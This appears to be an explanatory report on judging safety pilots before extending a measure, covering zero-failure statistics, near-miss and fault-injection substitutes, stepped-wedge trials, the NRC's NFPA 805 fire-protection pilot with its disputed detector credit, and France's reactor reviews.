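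Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss an example in which 167 patients receive a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up on scans. None has a serious reaction. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15 percent of patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8 percent, on the new agent's reaction rate, which is 12 times the old rate. If the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78 percent chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients, so the clean record provides almost no evidence about which agent is safer.

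The same rule works for failures per year. Suppose the planners set aside the fifth pilot plant, which they chose for being extreme, and the valve causes no serious leaks at the other four in five years. The upper bound from those 20 plant-years is 3/20, or 0.15 leaks per plant-year, which is 7.5 a year across 50 plants. Without any valves, the fleet has one serious leak every two years. To show at the same level of confidence that the valve causes fewer leaks than it prevents, the planners would need 600 plant-years with no leaks caused by the valve, which would take 150 years at four plants.

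An AI developer can collect trials much faster but also has far more use to cover. If a safeguard doesn't fail in 100,000 sessions, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 100,000. In a product with 10 million sessions a day, that allows for 300 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million clean sessions, or three days of traffic, and someone or something has to check them all. A filter that misses a dangerous request usually leaves no record of the miss, and an automatic checker may overlook the same requests. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero.

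Sessions may not be independent either. A user who finds a way past the filter can repeat it thousands of times and post it online, so a failure rate measured before the discovery may be useless a day later. At the plants, four valves from one batch may share a defect that shows up only in a hard frost. Until there is one, 20 plant-years provide much less evidence than the formula implies.

Plant-years also don't distinguish a large pilot from a long one. Twenty plants for one year and four plants for five years give the same bound. The larger pilot would reveal more about pipework that differs between plants, but it would miss a seal that hardens in its third year. The engineers should decide which kind of fault worries them more before they choose the number of plants and the length of the pilot.

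### Why the upper bound is a poor estimate

The pilot hasn't ruled out that the valve causes as many as 7.5 leaks a year, but no engineer would believe a rate that high, and the most likely rate may be far lower. Planners who used this upper bound as an estimate in the pilot-or-install formula would exaggerate the valve's danger and keep the other plants waiting too long.

Winkler and colleagues recommend combining the clean record with prior knowledge. For the contrast agent, they first assume that the new risk is probably close to the old 0.15 percent, with a 95 percent chance that it is below 0.75 percent. After 167 patients without a reaction, they estimate the risk at 0.022 percent, less than an eightieth of the upper bound calculated from the clean record alone.

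Smith and colleagues came to the problem through Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, the first baby to test positive in a trial screening program for genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three put the false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. This supposedly cautious bound understated her chance of having the disorder. It gave a chance of 1.8 percent, while their own estimate of the false-positive rate, based on the record and on advice from medical experts, gave 5.3 percent.

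The weakness of this approach is that its results depend heavily on the starting belief. Winkler and colleagues show that even the standard starting assumptions statisticians regard as neutral give very different answers when no failures have been observed. For the valve, the planners could write down their beliefs before the pilot, using records of similar valves in other industries, and let a skeptic repeat the calculation with more pessimistic ones.

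A count of zero is also the wrong target if some harm would occur anyway. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a safety study of an inhaled painkiller. If none of 1,250 patients had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have put the risk below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 liver problems in a group like this even if the drug caused none, so they added a comparison group. Similarly, plants without the valve also leak, so a leak at a pilot plant does not by itself show that the valve is faulty.

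### Substitutes for accidents that have not happened

Since the planners can't wait 150 years, they have to learn from something more frequent than serious leaks. They can cause failures on purpose, count near misses, or simulate accidents.

*Fault injection* means creating the problem the measure should handle, as the engineers do when they release test gas. After 300 releases without a failure, the chance that the valve fails to close is, by the rule of three, no more than 1 percent per release. The four plants would take thousands of years to have 300 real leaks. For an AI filter, testers can send dangerous requests and count how many get through.

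Fault injection tests only the faults that engineers have thought of. A valve that closes for a sudden burst in the middle of the pipe may miss a slow leak behind a wall. Likewise, testers of an AI filter may try old tricks and miss the new ones that real attackers invent. Fault injection also mainly tests whether the measure acts when it should. The ground-proximity system's main fault was false alarms, which a test that simulated only dangerous descents would have missed. Besides test releases, the engineers at the plants need many ordinary days of operation to see how often the valve closes for no reason.

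*Near misses*, events that could have become accidents, are more common than accidents and happen under real conditions, but the count depends on who chooses to report them. Porter and Loomis searched about 23,000 confidential reports from pilots and controllers, covering July 1976 to October 1980, and found 258 about the danger of flying into terrain or obstacles, or about false terrain alarms. Reports peaked in early 1978, and Porter and Loomis could not find a reason. Complaints about false alarms rose from six in 1977 to 11 in 1978, then fell to four in 1979. An analyst in 1978 might have concluded that the warning systems were getting worse, even though the crashes they were meant to prevent had almost stopped.

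A successful measure can even increase the number of near-miss reports. In 18 of the incidents in the NASA study, one of the two systems gave the first warning. Without it, some of those flights would have crashed, and others might have passed the hill without the crew knowing how close they had come, so neither group would have produced a near-miss report. At the plants, a valve that logs every small leak it stops will make the pilot sites look leakier than sites without the valve.

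Pilots' opinions of the system had a similar bias. They heard every false alarm, but the system saved few of them from a crash. One told the reporting program that the system was more likely to cause an accident than to prevent one, which is the opposite of what the crash figures suggest.

Simulation lets engineers replay an accident with the measure in place. Before the FAA required an improved terrain-warning system that looks ahead of the aircraft, a government research center studied past crashes. *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (Potter, 2006) reports the center's conclusion that the new system could have prevented 95 to 100 percent of them. By May 2006, 14 months after the final deadline, no US-registered airplane with the system had had the kind of crash it was designed to prevent.

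Replaying crashes works best for geometric questions, such as whether the alarm would have sounded early enough for the aircraft to climb. The replay has to assume that the crew would have obeyed the alarm, though some crews with the older system did not. Since it covers only flights that crashed, it can't show how often the alarm would sound on safe flights.

Simulation is even harder when a measure changes how people behave toward one another. Congress set a deadline for collision-avoidance equipment, which tells flight crews to climb or descend away from other aircraft, while its effects on controllers and traffic were still uncertain. *Implementing TCAS* reports general agreement that those effects would stay unknown until much of the fleet carried the equipment. The human element made realistic simulation "extremely difficult". A pilot at a few sites also can't show effects that appear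 only when a measure is widespread, and the taxi tests of the third brake light may have had this limitation.

Each substitute has a different weakness, so it helps to use more than one. If the valve closes in every test release but is also logged closing twice a week without a leak, the engineers know the problem is in the sensor rather than the valve mechanism. Before the pilot, the planners should also decide how they expect the substitute to relate to real accidents, then check that expectation once the measure has spread to enough sites.

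### Learning during the extension

In a *stepped-wedge trial*, researchers study the measure while it is being extended to all the sites. Every site begins without the measure, and the sites then receive it in waves, in random order. Researchers record results at every site in every period, so they can compare sites that have the measure with those still waiting for it.

Suppose the planners divide the plants at random into four groups. The table shows how many periods each group has had the valve, including the current one. Zero means the group does not have it yet.

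| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This design suits a measure that people already expect to work. *The stepped wedge trial design*, a review of early trials of this kind, found that researchers often chose it because withholding a promising treatment seemed unethical or because they couldn't supply every site at once. If the fitters can reach only a quarter of the plants in each period, the trial adds no delay, but it does require a random order, which managers may dislike. *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* (Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues, 2015) discusses a study of hospital wards whose investigators decided against a random order for ethical and logistical reasons. If managers set the order instead, the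 eager sites may go first, which would bring back site selection bias.

The design's main weakness is that periods with the measure come later, on average, than periods without it. Suppose the valve is useless, but crews at all the plants are getting better at dealing with leaks, so the time they take to stop a test release falls by a minute each period, from ten minutes to six. In the table, groups average nine minutes without the valve and seven with it, so a simple comparison would make the valve appear to save two minutes. *Mixed effects approach to the analysis of the stepped wedge cluster randomised trial* (Nickless, Voysey and Yu, 2015) gives the example of a general drive to improve a service, which can make an ineffective treatment appear to work.

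The remedy is to compare groups within the same period. Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes (2017), in *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples*, set out the basic model, which Hussey and Hughes proposed:

*Y*ᵢⱼₗ = *β*₀ + *β*ⱼ + *θX*ᵢⱼ + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼₗ

For the valve, *Y*ᵢⱼₗ is the time it takes to stop test release *l* at plant *i* in period *j*. *β*₀ is a baseline time, and *β*ⱼ is the amount by which period *j* differs from it at every plant. *X*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the plant has the valve in that period and 0 otherwise, so *θ* is the effect of the valve. *u*ᵢ is the lasting difference between plant *i* and the average plant, due to a slow crew for example, and *e*ᵢⱼₗ is the random variation between releases. In the useless-valve example, *β*ⱼ accounts for the crews' improvement, and the estimate of *θ* is zero.

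Leaving out the time term *β*ⱼ can reverse a result. Hemming and colleagues reanalyzed a trial of training for ten English midwifery teams, with 2,864 women over 39 weeks. The training encouraged midwives to offer a membrane sweep, a procedure that can start labor without drugs. The training appeared to increase the number of sweeps when the analysis ignored time, but adjusting for time reversed the direction of the estimated effect. Hemming and colleagues also reviewed 32 published stepped-wedge trials, of which only 17 had clearly allowed for changes over time in their main result.

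The basic model still assumes that time affects every site equally. If a new safety manager improves the crews in group A alone, *β*ⱼ can't account for the improvement, and the estimated effect of the valve may include it. The same problem arises when a developer updates the AI model in some of its products before others. Analysts can add terms that let the trend differ between groups or individual sites, but each added term leaves less data for estimating the effect of the measure.

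The model also assumes that the measure takes full effect immediately and that the effect then stays constant. In *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary*, Lee, Turner and Kenny (2025) warn that the estimate can be severely misleading if the effect depends on how long a site has had the measure. *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies with time* makes the same point about treatments that take time to work.

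The table shows how large the error can be. Suppose the valve saves one minute in a group's first period with it, two in the second, three in the third and four in the fourth, as crews learn to use it. When lasting differences between plants are large compared with the random variation, the basic model estimates a saving of only half a minute, which is less than the valve saved even in the first period. This happens because the model partly compares groups that have just received the valve with groups that already had it. The earlier groups are still improving, and the model attributes their improvement to a general trend. Analysts can avoid this by estimating a separate effect for each period since fitting, though this requires more data.

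A stepped-wedge trial does little to solve the problem of rare accidents. Over five years, the 50 plants would have only two or three serious leaks even if none of them had a valve, too few to compare one group with another. The trial would have to rely on test releases or another substitute for real leaks.

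## Reviewing the pilot in detail

When a pilot ends, reviewers have to decide which of its results other sites may rely on. A sound result saves those sites from repeating the work, but they can adopt a weak one just as easily. Both happened when the NRC piloted a new approach to fire protection at the Harris plant in North Carolina and the Oconee plant in South Carolina from August 2005 to December 2010. Later plants got a tested way to apply for the new approach. They also got an estimate of how much one kind of smoke detector reduces risk, but the NRC withdrew that estimate in 2016 after its own tests failed to support it.

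### A fire rule based on risk

The NRC's older fire rule requires each plant to protect enough equipment to shut the reactor down safely after a fire. According to the NRC's *Overview of the Alternate Fire Protection Rule*, the requirements were written before engineers had numerical methods for assessing fire risk. In 2004, the agency adopted a voluntary alternative based on NFPA 805, a standard from the National Fire Protection Association, partly to reduce the number of exemptions plants needed.

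A plant that chooses the alternative relies on *probabilistic risk assessment*, a calculation of how often accidents are likely to damage the reactor core and which failures contribute most. It also needs a *license amendment*, a change to its operating license that the NRC must approve.

To estimate the risk from fire in one place, the analyst multiplies four numbers: how often a fire starts there, the share of those fires that are severe enough to threaten important equipment, the probability that nobody puts the fire out in time, and the probability that losing the equipment leads to core damage. Suppose an electrical cabinet has a fire once in 1,000 years and one such fire in five is severe. Crews fail to stop one in ten of the severe fires in time, and one in 100 of those failures leads to core damage. The cabinet contributes 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 core-damage accidents per year, or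 one in five million years. The analyst then adds up the results for every place a fire could start.

If the company claims that a new detector makes crews ten times less likely to fail, the cabinet's calculated risk falls tenfold, so reviewers need to know what the claim is based on.

### How the NRC reviewed the two plants

The two volunteers were Progress Energy, which ran Harris, and Duke Energy, which ran the three reactors at Oconee. Nearly three years passed between the start of the pilot and the first application. During that time, NRC staff visited the plants to observe the preparations and published reports on their visits. The staff also issued a first guide to the new rule in June 2006.

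A month later, the NRC endorsed an industry proposal for a public question-and-answer process. A company that found the guidance unclear filled in a form that identified the passage, described the problem and any disagreement with the NRC, and proposed an answer. Staff and industry discussed open questions at monthly public meetings. The process settled about 40 technical issues, and in December 2009 the staff included some of the answers in a revised guide.

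That was six months before the NRC approved either plant. Other companies could start using the answers early, but no application that relied on them had yet been through a complete review.

The two applications arrived a day apart. The NRC's *NFPA 805 Pilot License Amendment Request Review & Infrastructure Update* (2010) lists the steps for Harris, and the NRC's *NFPA 805 Pilot License Amendment Request Review Schedule Update* (2010) lists those for Oconee. The table adds the later steps from the approval documents.

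| Step | Harris | Oconee |
|---|---|---|
| Company applies | May 29, 2008 | May 30, 2008; second part October 31 |
| NRC reports on its first check of the application | September 26, 2008 | February 2, 2009 |
| NRC sends its plan for a site audit | March 10, 2009 | February 12, 2009 |
| Company submits a revised application | None | April 14, 2010 |
| Company's supplementary letters | 7 | 12 |
| NRC approves | June 28, 2010 | December 29, 2010 |

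In a site audit, reviewers examine the plant and the calculations behind the application, so they don't depend only on what the company chose to send. At Harris, the exchange continued well after the audit. The NRC issued its audit summary in May 2009, and its approval letter lists five further supplements after that date. According to the NRC's license text for Oconee, Duke revised its application almost two years after first applying. Duke then sent five more letters, the last a week before approval.

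Nuclear Engineering International's *Harris is first to use new fire protection standards* reports that the analysis also led Harris to install another fire detection system and another diesel generator.

### What later plants received

Because the pilot was mainly a rehearsal of the review, much of what it produced concerned the review. Later plants got a standard application, so each company had to answer the same questions. The NRC's reviewers got training and a standard *safety evaluation*, the document in which the agency explains why it considers a change safe. A group of people who had reviewed the pilots helped keep judgments consistent across plants.

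These tools would be just as useful for the gas valve. Every plant could report on a standard form how much pipe lies beyond the valve and who maintains the sensor. Inspectors who had seen the valve loosen a joint at the fifth pilot plant could tell other inspectors what to look for. But a mistake in a standard form can be repeated at every plant. If the form has no question about worn joints, the regulator may approve 45 valves without learning which plants have worn joints.

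The industry's more basic criticism was that the NRC was piloting an untested risk-assessment method as part of a licensing decision. The NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research organization, had published their joint guide to fire risk assessment only in 2005, the year the pilot began. When a gap in the method emerged, a company with a pending application needed an answer soon, and an unfavorable one could force it to make expensive changes.

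A separate trial of the method would have let engineers look for gaps while no license depended on the answer. It would also have delayed the new rule, and some gaps might not have been found until a company had to justify a real decision. The critics were right about the pressure, though in the case that later caused the most trouble, it led to an answer that favored the industry.

### How a detector earned a credit of 50

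One location at Harris had a fire risk high enough to endanger the approval. Gallucci (2019), a retired NRC risk analyst who had worked on the question at the agency, describes the company's options in *Risk-Reduction Credit for Very Early Warning Fire Detection at Nuclear Power Plants*. The company could have rerouted cables, built fire barriers or installed equipment to put fires out. Instead, it proposed the cheaper option of putting very early warning smoke detectors inside the electrical cabinets.

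In a typical system of this kind, a fan draws air from the cabinet through a pipe to a highly sensitive sensor. An overheating part can give off particles for minutes or hours before it catches fire. If the sensor detects them, the control room can send someone to stand by with an extinguisher, or to find the part and cut its power.

The dispute was over the *credit*, the factor by which a plant could divide its calculated fire risk for having these detectors. The 2005 guide treated a detector inside the cabinet as giving the crew five extra minutes. In the guide's model, the probability that an electrical fire is still burning after *t* minutes of firefighting is e^(−0.0975*t*), so putting one out takes about ten minutes on average. Five extra minutes reduce that probability by a factor of e^(0.0975 × 5), or 1.6. According to Gallucci, Harris needed a factor of 100.

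In March 2008, the Nuclear Energy Institute brought the question into the public process with a form, *Incipient Fire Detection Systems* (2008), asking how a risk assessment should treat such detectors. That December, EPRI published a method for calculating the credit in a report it called interim.

*Determining the Effectiveness, Limitations, and Operator Response for Very Early Warning Fire Detection Systems* (Taylor, Cooper and colleagues, 2016), the NRC study also known as NUREG-2180, describes the method's assumptions. EPRI assumed that the detectors would give at least about an hour's warning, based on manufacturers' claims and the goals of a standard for telecommunications buildings. It also assumed that a technician would arrive within 15 minutes and that staff would stop about 99.9 percent of overheating parts from catching fire. In EPRI's first example, the detectors prevented 99.4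 percent of fires, leaving 0.6 percent and giving a credit of 1 ÷ 0.006, or 167. In its second example, a less capable system prevented 50.3 percent, giving a credit of only about two. The credit depended almost entirely on how capable the analyst assumed the system to be.

A team of NRC fire engineers and risk analysts, including Gallucci, instead used a detector manufacturer's test results to estimate a credit between three and ten, with a best estimate of about five. Gallucci recounts that the pilot company objected and suggested it might leave the program. While the team's risk expert was briefly away, managers gave the question to senior advisers and other staff, who relied heavily on EPRI's report. In November 2009, the NRC issued an interim position with a credit of up to 50.

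That number came from a short calculation in the position, which assumed that the detector would be working 99 percent of the time, that the crew would respond properly to 99 percent of warnings, and that someone waiting at the cabinet would stop 99.9 percent of fires from spreading. Multiplying these figures gives a 97.9 percent chance of success. The remaining 2.1 percent is about 1 in 48, which became the credit of 50. The calculation also assumed that every fire in a qualifying cabinet would smolder long enough to give at least an hour's warning.

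Gallucci also found that the diagram behind the calculation wrongly labeled the successful outcome "no fire". The position gave no credit for cutting the power before a fire started, and the cabinet where the fire began was damaged in every outcome. The detectors were supposed to stop the fire from spreading, but a plant could use the label to claim that they also protected the equipment in the burning cabinet.

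The story of the reassigned team comes from Gallucci, who was on the team that lost the argument. However, the NRC's own history supports his complaint about the evidence. Taylor and colleagues wrote that the interim position rested on vendors' expectations and an industry standard's performance goals, and that applicable data were lacking.

The position spread beyond Harris in September 2010, when the NRC and EPRI included it in a supplement to their risk-assessment guide, which other plants used. Gallucci reports that pilot and later plants used the credit as needed, though not all installed the detectors or claimed the full amount. Nearly half of the country's commercial reactors eventually adopted the new fire rule.

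### What the tests found

In June 2010, the month the NRC approved Harris, the agency's reactor licensing office asked for research to check the interim position. Scientists from the National Institute of Standards and Technology later heated wires, circuit boards and other parts inside cabinets, slowly enough to imitate a component that overheats before it burns. The main tests lasted from about 15 minutes to four hours. They compared five air-sampling systems from three manufacturers with a sensitive spot detector and two ordinary smoke detectors.

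The table gives Taylor and colleagues' statistical estimates of how often each type, mounted inside a cabinet, failed to respond before the test ended. Strong ventilation means at least 100 air changes an hour.

| Detector | Missed, little or no forced ventilation | Missed, strong ventilation |
|---|---|---|
| Air-sampling, cloud chamber | 0.3% | 2% |
| Air-sampling, light scattering, first maker | 53% | No data |
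| Air-sampling, light scattering, second maker | 19% | 37% |
| Sensitive spot detector | 26% | No data |
| Ordinary ionization detector | 10% | 79% |
| Ordinary photoelectric detector | 77% | No data |

The cloud chamber, which Harris used, did best by far. In cabinets with little airflow, the light-scattering systems, also sold for very early warning, missed more than an ordinary ionization detector. The single credit for every "very early" detector had therefore covered products that performed very differently. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the cloud chamber ran at its maker's recommended sensitivity, which has no direct equivalent on the other systems' scale.

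The assumption that fires would smolder for an hour also failed. Two NRC staff members searched records of past cabinet fires for signs of a slow stage lasting at least about 30 minutes. Of 13 fires in low-voltage control cabinets, six had a slow stage, two did not, and five records were too vague to tell. From those few cases, Taylor and colleagues estimated that 28 percent of such fires give too little warning, with a range from 8 to 54 percent. For power cabinets, the estimate was 50 percent. In one fire, a wiring mistake started flames within seconds of an operator turning a switch.

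One of Taylor and colleagues' examples shows how much the fast fires matter. In a bank of ten control cabinets, a fire will damage an important cable after 12 minutes. If the detector gives enough warning, someone is waiting at the cabinet and has a 2 percent chance of failing to put the fire out in time. If the fire starts too fast for that, the chance of failure is 31 percent. The overall chance is about

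0.72 × 0.02 + 0.28 × 0.31 = 0.10

Detector failures and human error raise it to 0.11 for the cloud chamber, which gives a credit of about nine. The credits were about five and seven for the light-scattering systems and six for the ordinary ionization detector.

Even a perfect detector and a perfect crew could not have earned a credit of 50 in this example. The fast fires alone contribute 0.28 × 0.31, or 0.087, which limits the credit to about 12. The limit would be about 40 if only 8 percent of fires were fast, the lowest figure in the range, and six if 54 percent were. Given these limits, the first staff team's range of three to ten looks reasonable.

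The credit of nine also assumes that, without a detector in the cabinet, nobody would put the fire out in time. If the room already has ordinary ceiling detectors, those alone give a credit of nearly three. Adding the cloud chamber raises the total to just under ten, so it contributes a factor of about 3.4.

Some of the remaining assumptions favored the detectors. Researchers who visited sites already using them found that systems were out of service for longer at sites new to the technology, probably because staff did not yet understand how to start up and maintain them. Taylor and colleagues left this early downtime out of their estimate. Every plant that installs a new system goes through such a period, so the estimate applies better to experienced users than to plants in the first year of an extension.

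The NRC took much longer to correct the credit than to grant it. By March 2013, preliminary results showed little difference between ordinary ionization detectors and the air-sampling systems inside cabinets. The NRC then ordered larger tests, and a public draft in 2015 drew about 200 comments. The agency retired the interim position in July 2016, almost seven years after issuing it, and published the final study that December. According to NRC dates, the agency approved new fire programs at at least six plants between the preliminary results and the retirement, but a plant with an approved program may not have used the credit.

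### How much calculated risk the credit could hide

Gallucci estimated how far a plant's fire risk might rise if it had used the credit of 50 and then lost it. He took the 2005 guide's factor of 1.6 as the replacement, since it was the only other accepted method when the position came out. Replacing 50 with 1.6 cuts the credit about 30-fold. If the fires that received the credit make up a share *s* of the plant's total fire risk, and the credit is cut *r*-fold, the new total is

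*r* × *s* + (1 − *s*)

times the old one. From the applications of eight plants, Gallucci found that electrical cabinet fires made up between 6 and 60 percent of fire risk. At 6 percent, the total becomes 30 × 0.06 + 0.94, or 2.74 times as high. At 60 percent, it becomes 30 × 0.6 + 0.4, or 18.4 times as high.

The first row of the table gives Gallucci's figures. The other two rows apply his formula to the first staff team's best estimate and to the credit of nine from the cabinet example.

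| Credit that replaces 50 | Cut in credit | Total risk if the share is 6% | Total risk if the share is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | About 30-fold | 2.74 times | 18.4 times |
| 5 | 10-fold | 1.54 times | 6.4 times |
| 9 | About 5.6-fold | 1.27 times | 3.7 times |

Gallucci's largest figure is close to a worst case. It assumes that every cabinet fire in the plant's assessment had received the full credit. He calculates that if only half had, the increases would be 1.87 and 9.7 times. The largest figure also uses the lowest replacement credit, which the later tests suggest is too low for the best detectors.

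A plant's credit matters because it may have led the company to leave safety work undone. Cutting the credit later doesn't make the plant more dangerous, since the cabinets and detectors stay the same. In one of Gallucci's examples, the smaller credit raises a plant's calculated risk from 7 core-damage accidents in 100,000 years to about 1 in 1,000, which is outside the range the NRC would accept. With that credit, the company would have had to reroute cables, add barriers or produce a better analysis before getting its approval. Even the smallest increase in the table, 27 percent, could push a plant over the limit if it was already close.

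### Objections from both sides

The tests showed that 50 was too high but did not establish what should replace it. In a formal dissent from November 2016, published by the NRC, Gallucci argued that the new method was still too generous. The method assumed that control room staff would send someone to the cabinet as soon as a warning came in, and that this person would stay until the fire started, however long that took. It also assumed that the person would put out the fire as fast as crews do in the main control room, where it takes 3.1 minutes on average, compared with 10.2 minutes for other electrical fires.

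When Gallucci used the slower figure in the cabinet example, the chance of failure rose from 0.11 to 0.31, which cut the credit from nine to about three. He recommended a maximum credit of about five for detectors inside cabinets.

The strongest of these points concerns how long someone would wait. NEI's *Incipient Detection for Fire Prevention and Suppression* (2017), a draft industry proposal, mentions a 2015 case in which the slow stage lasted 90 hours. A plant could keep a person beside a cabinet for almost four days, but only with a firm procedure and enough staff. Using the slowest figure is too pessimistic, though, since someone already at the cabinet should do better than a crew that has to be called. Taylor and colleagues had calculated an average of about five minutes for fires that began with someone in the room, but they used it only for detectors that cover a whole room. Using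 that average in the cabinet example would give a credit of about six.

Gallucci later filed a second formal objection. By his account, the NRC accepted that his alternatives were technically defensible but kept the new method.

The industry objected from the opposite side. In *Industry Response to the July 1, 2016 Letter on Retirement*, Anderson (2016) wrote for NEI that the NRC was retiring the old position too soon, because its replacement was still an incomplete draft. The industry had tested the draft method on paper and found that its results did not fit operating experience. Both sides agreed that the detectors improved safety, but Anderson warned that plants would be less likely to install and maintain them because they would gain little credit for doing so.

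A regulator should take that warning seriously, but it isn't evidence that the credit should be larger. An inflated credit encourages plants to install detectors but also lets them avoid other protection that might do more. If the NRC wanted more detectors, it could have required them or rewarded plants for installing them in some other way, without changing the estimate of what detectors do.

Anderson's stronger argument was that the new method gave standard credit for putting a fire out before it spread but not for preventing one. A crew that finds an overheating part early can cut its power and prevent the fire, but a plant could claim credit for this only through a detailed analysis of its own. The 2017 proposal describes four events at Harris between 2013 and 2016 in which the detectors warned of overheating parts and staff dealt with them before any fire. From these, the industry estimated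 a 10 percent chance that a crew would fail to prevent a fire after such a warning.

The four cases are real successes, but they are a small sample for setting a number that other plants would copy. With no failures in four attempts, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 53 percent. Nobody knows how many of the four parts would have caught fire if left alone, and the proposal acknowledges that the faster a crew acts, the less anyone learns about what would have happened. In two other cases, detectors gave one to two hours' warning of trouble in a power panel across the room, but a fire still broke out. The plant had no plan for using its cabinet detectors to warn of trouble elsewhere in the room.

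A 2024 EPRI supplement to the NRC study updated the method without returning to the old position. It used data on fires from 2010 to 2014 to revise the rate at which crews put out fires after a warning from detectors that cover a whole room. It also explained how to combine the method with a newer one for fires that crews can interrupt at an early stage.

### A checklist for reviewers

The NRC's experience suggests what to do before approving a pilot's results for other sites. The examples use the gas valve.

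1. List every number that other sites will copy, and record whether it comes from tests, operating records, a manufacturer or someone's judgment. "The valve stops 80 percent of leaks" needs a source beside it.

2. Find the assumption that limits the result most, and ask for data on that one first. For the detectors, it was the share of fires that start too fast. For the valve, it might be the share of leaks that begin beyond it.

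3. Compare the measure with the protection that sites already have, such as patrols.

4. Have someone outside the project redo the arithmetic and check the labels on the diagrams. The industry's 2017 draft gives one failure probability as 0.75, where its own formula gives 0.5.

5. Calculate what happens if the benefit turns out to be a fifth or a tenth of the claim. If a plant would then fail the safety limit, ask for better evidence or additional protection before approving it.

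6. Approve the product that was tested, at the settings used in the test. A result for one maker's valve should not cover every valve with the same name.

7. Keep the decision about evidence away from the people who have to finish the pilot on time. If managers replace a review team or overrule its estimate, they should publish the reasons along with any dissent.

8. Give each interim answer an end date and say who may use it. Until tests confirm the answer, limit it to the pilot sites or require the others to keep their existing protection.

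9. Start the confirming tests before other sites begin to rely on the answer, and agree beforehand on the result that would cancel it.

10. Keep a register of the sites that use each interim answer and what they decided not to do because of it. If the valve's benefit shrinks, the regulator can then find the plants that gave up their patrols.

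## Working out what carries over to each other site

Once the reviewers know which pilot results are sound, the engineers have to decide which of those results hold at the other 45 plants. A pilot supports many claims, and the engineers need to assess each one separately because each depends on different features of a site.

### Sorting the claims

1. Write down every claim the pilot supports, with the conditions under which the engineers observed it. "The valve works" is too vague. "The valve shuts fully within four seconds of a signal, at temperatures down to −10°C" is something another plant can compare with its own conditions.

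2. Beside each claim, name the site features it depends on. It helps to ask what would have to be different at another plant for the claim to be false.

3. Mark each claim as settled once for all sites, to be checked at each site, or to be shown afresh.

4. For each check, state the measurement, the pass mark and who does the measuring. For each settled claim, state what would reopen it.

A generic review can settle any claim that depends only on features all the sites share. If a claim depends on something that varies between sites, and the engineers understand how it affects the result, a check at each site is enough. For example, if they know how much wear a pipe joint can have before the valve's pressure surge loosens it, a technician can measure the joints at each plant. The engineers need new evidence for a claim if the pilot included nothing like the new site, or if nobody knows how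 the difference affects the result. A seal that worked at five mild sites may fail at a plant with winters of −25°C, so they have to test it in the cold.

Sorting the claims separately matters because all of them usually have to hold at a plant. If eight independent claims each have a 95 percent chance of holding at a new plant, the chance that all eight hold is only 66 percent.

Settled claims may need to be checked again if the measure changes or if the system underneath it changes, such as the AI model under a safeguard. For example, making the valve close more slowly to protect weak joints lets more gas escape before it shuts, so the pilot's estimates of how many leaks it prevents are too high for the new version.

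The joint inspection should continue even after a run of passes, because it costs little compared with a burst joint. If six of the 45 plants had bad joints, there would still be a 7 percent chance that the first 15, picked at random, would all pass. All six would then be among the other 30.

### How France divides its reactor reviews

The state-owned company EDF runs all of France's power reactors and built them in series. Thirty-two produce about 900 megawatts of electricity (MWe) each, and 20 produce about 1,300. French law requires a safety review of each reactor every ten years. The fourth review is especially demanding because designers assumed a 40-year life for some of the equipment. EDF also has to bring the old reactors closer to the safety level of the newest ones. The regulator was the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN) until January 2025, when it merged with most of its technical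 adviser to form ASNR.

Each review has a generic phase for the reactor model and a specific phase for each reactor. The generic phase takes five to six years, according to EDF's *Rapport annuel sur la mise en œuvre des prescriptions du 4e réexamen* (2026). ASNR reports that almost 160 engineers and researchers spent over 180,000 hours on the technical assessment for the 1,300 MWe reactors. That is about 9,000 hours for each of the 20 reactors. Repeating the whole assessment for each one would have taken up to 3.6 million hours, though reviewers would have become faster with practice.

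Many subjects have a common part and a local part. The table gives examples from both models.

| Subject | Settled for the model | Left to each site or reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor vessel | Calculations showing no risk of sudden rupture in the next ten years | Inspection of each vessel |
| Ageing | Analysis of how equipment of this type ages | Analysis of the reactor's own equipment during its outage |
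| Natural hazards | Method for setting the level of hazard | The earthquakes, floods and heat expected there |
| Emergency water | Design of the supply system | Whether the well yields enough water and the soil can support the tank |

The vessel calculation would be of little use without the inspections, because it assumes that no vessel has a larger flaw than the engineers allowed for.

Some requirements apply only to a group of reactors within a model. Bugey's four 900 MWe reactors have an older design than the other 28, and ASN told EDF in 2024 that they would need a specific review process in the next round. They had already needed separate work in the fourth round, when EDF had to identify the rooms where losing the fixed sprinklers would weaken fire protection most. EDF finished this for the other 28 reactors in 2024 but needed a separate study for Bugey in 2025, which concluded that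 the existing protection was enough.

### Starting before the generic decision

ASN accepted the general objectives for the 900 MWe reactors, with some additional requests, in April 2016. EDF set out its planned measures in September 2018 and began the first of the long outages, at Tricastin 1, in 2019. ASN did not issue its decision on the conditions for all 32 reactors until February 23, 2021, after its expert groups had met 12 times, according to World Nuclear News' *French regulator approves 50-year operation of 900 MWe reactors* (2021).

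Starting early let EDF keep to the ten-year cycle and install improvements before all the arguments were settled. It also exposed practical problems at one reactor before work began at others. The risk was that ASN would reject a measure already in place or ask for others, and EDF would have to return to the reactor to do more work.

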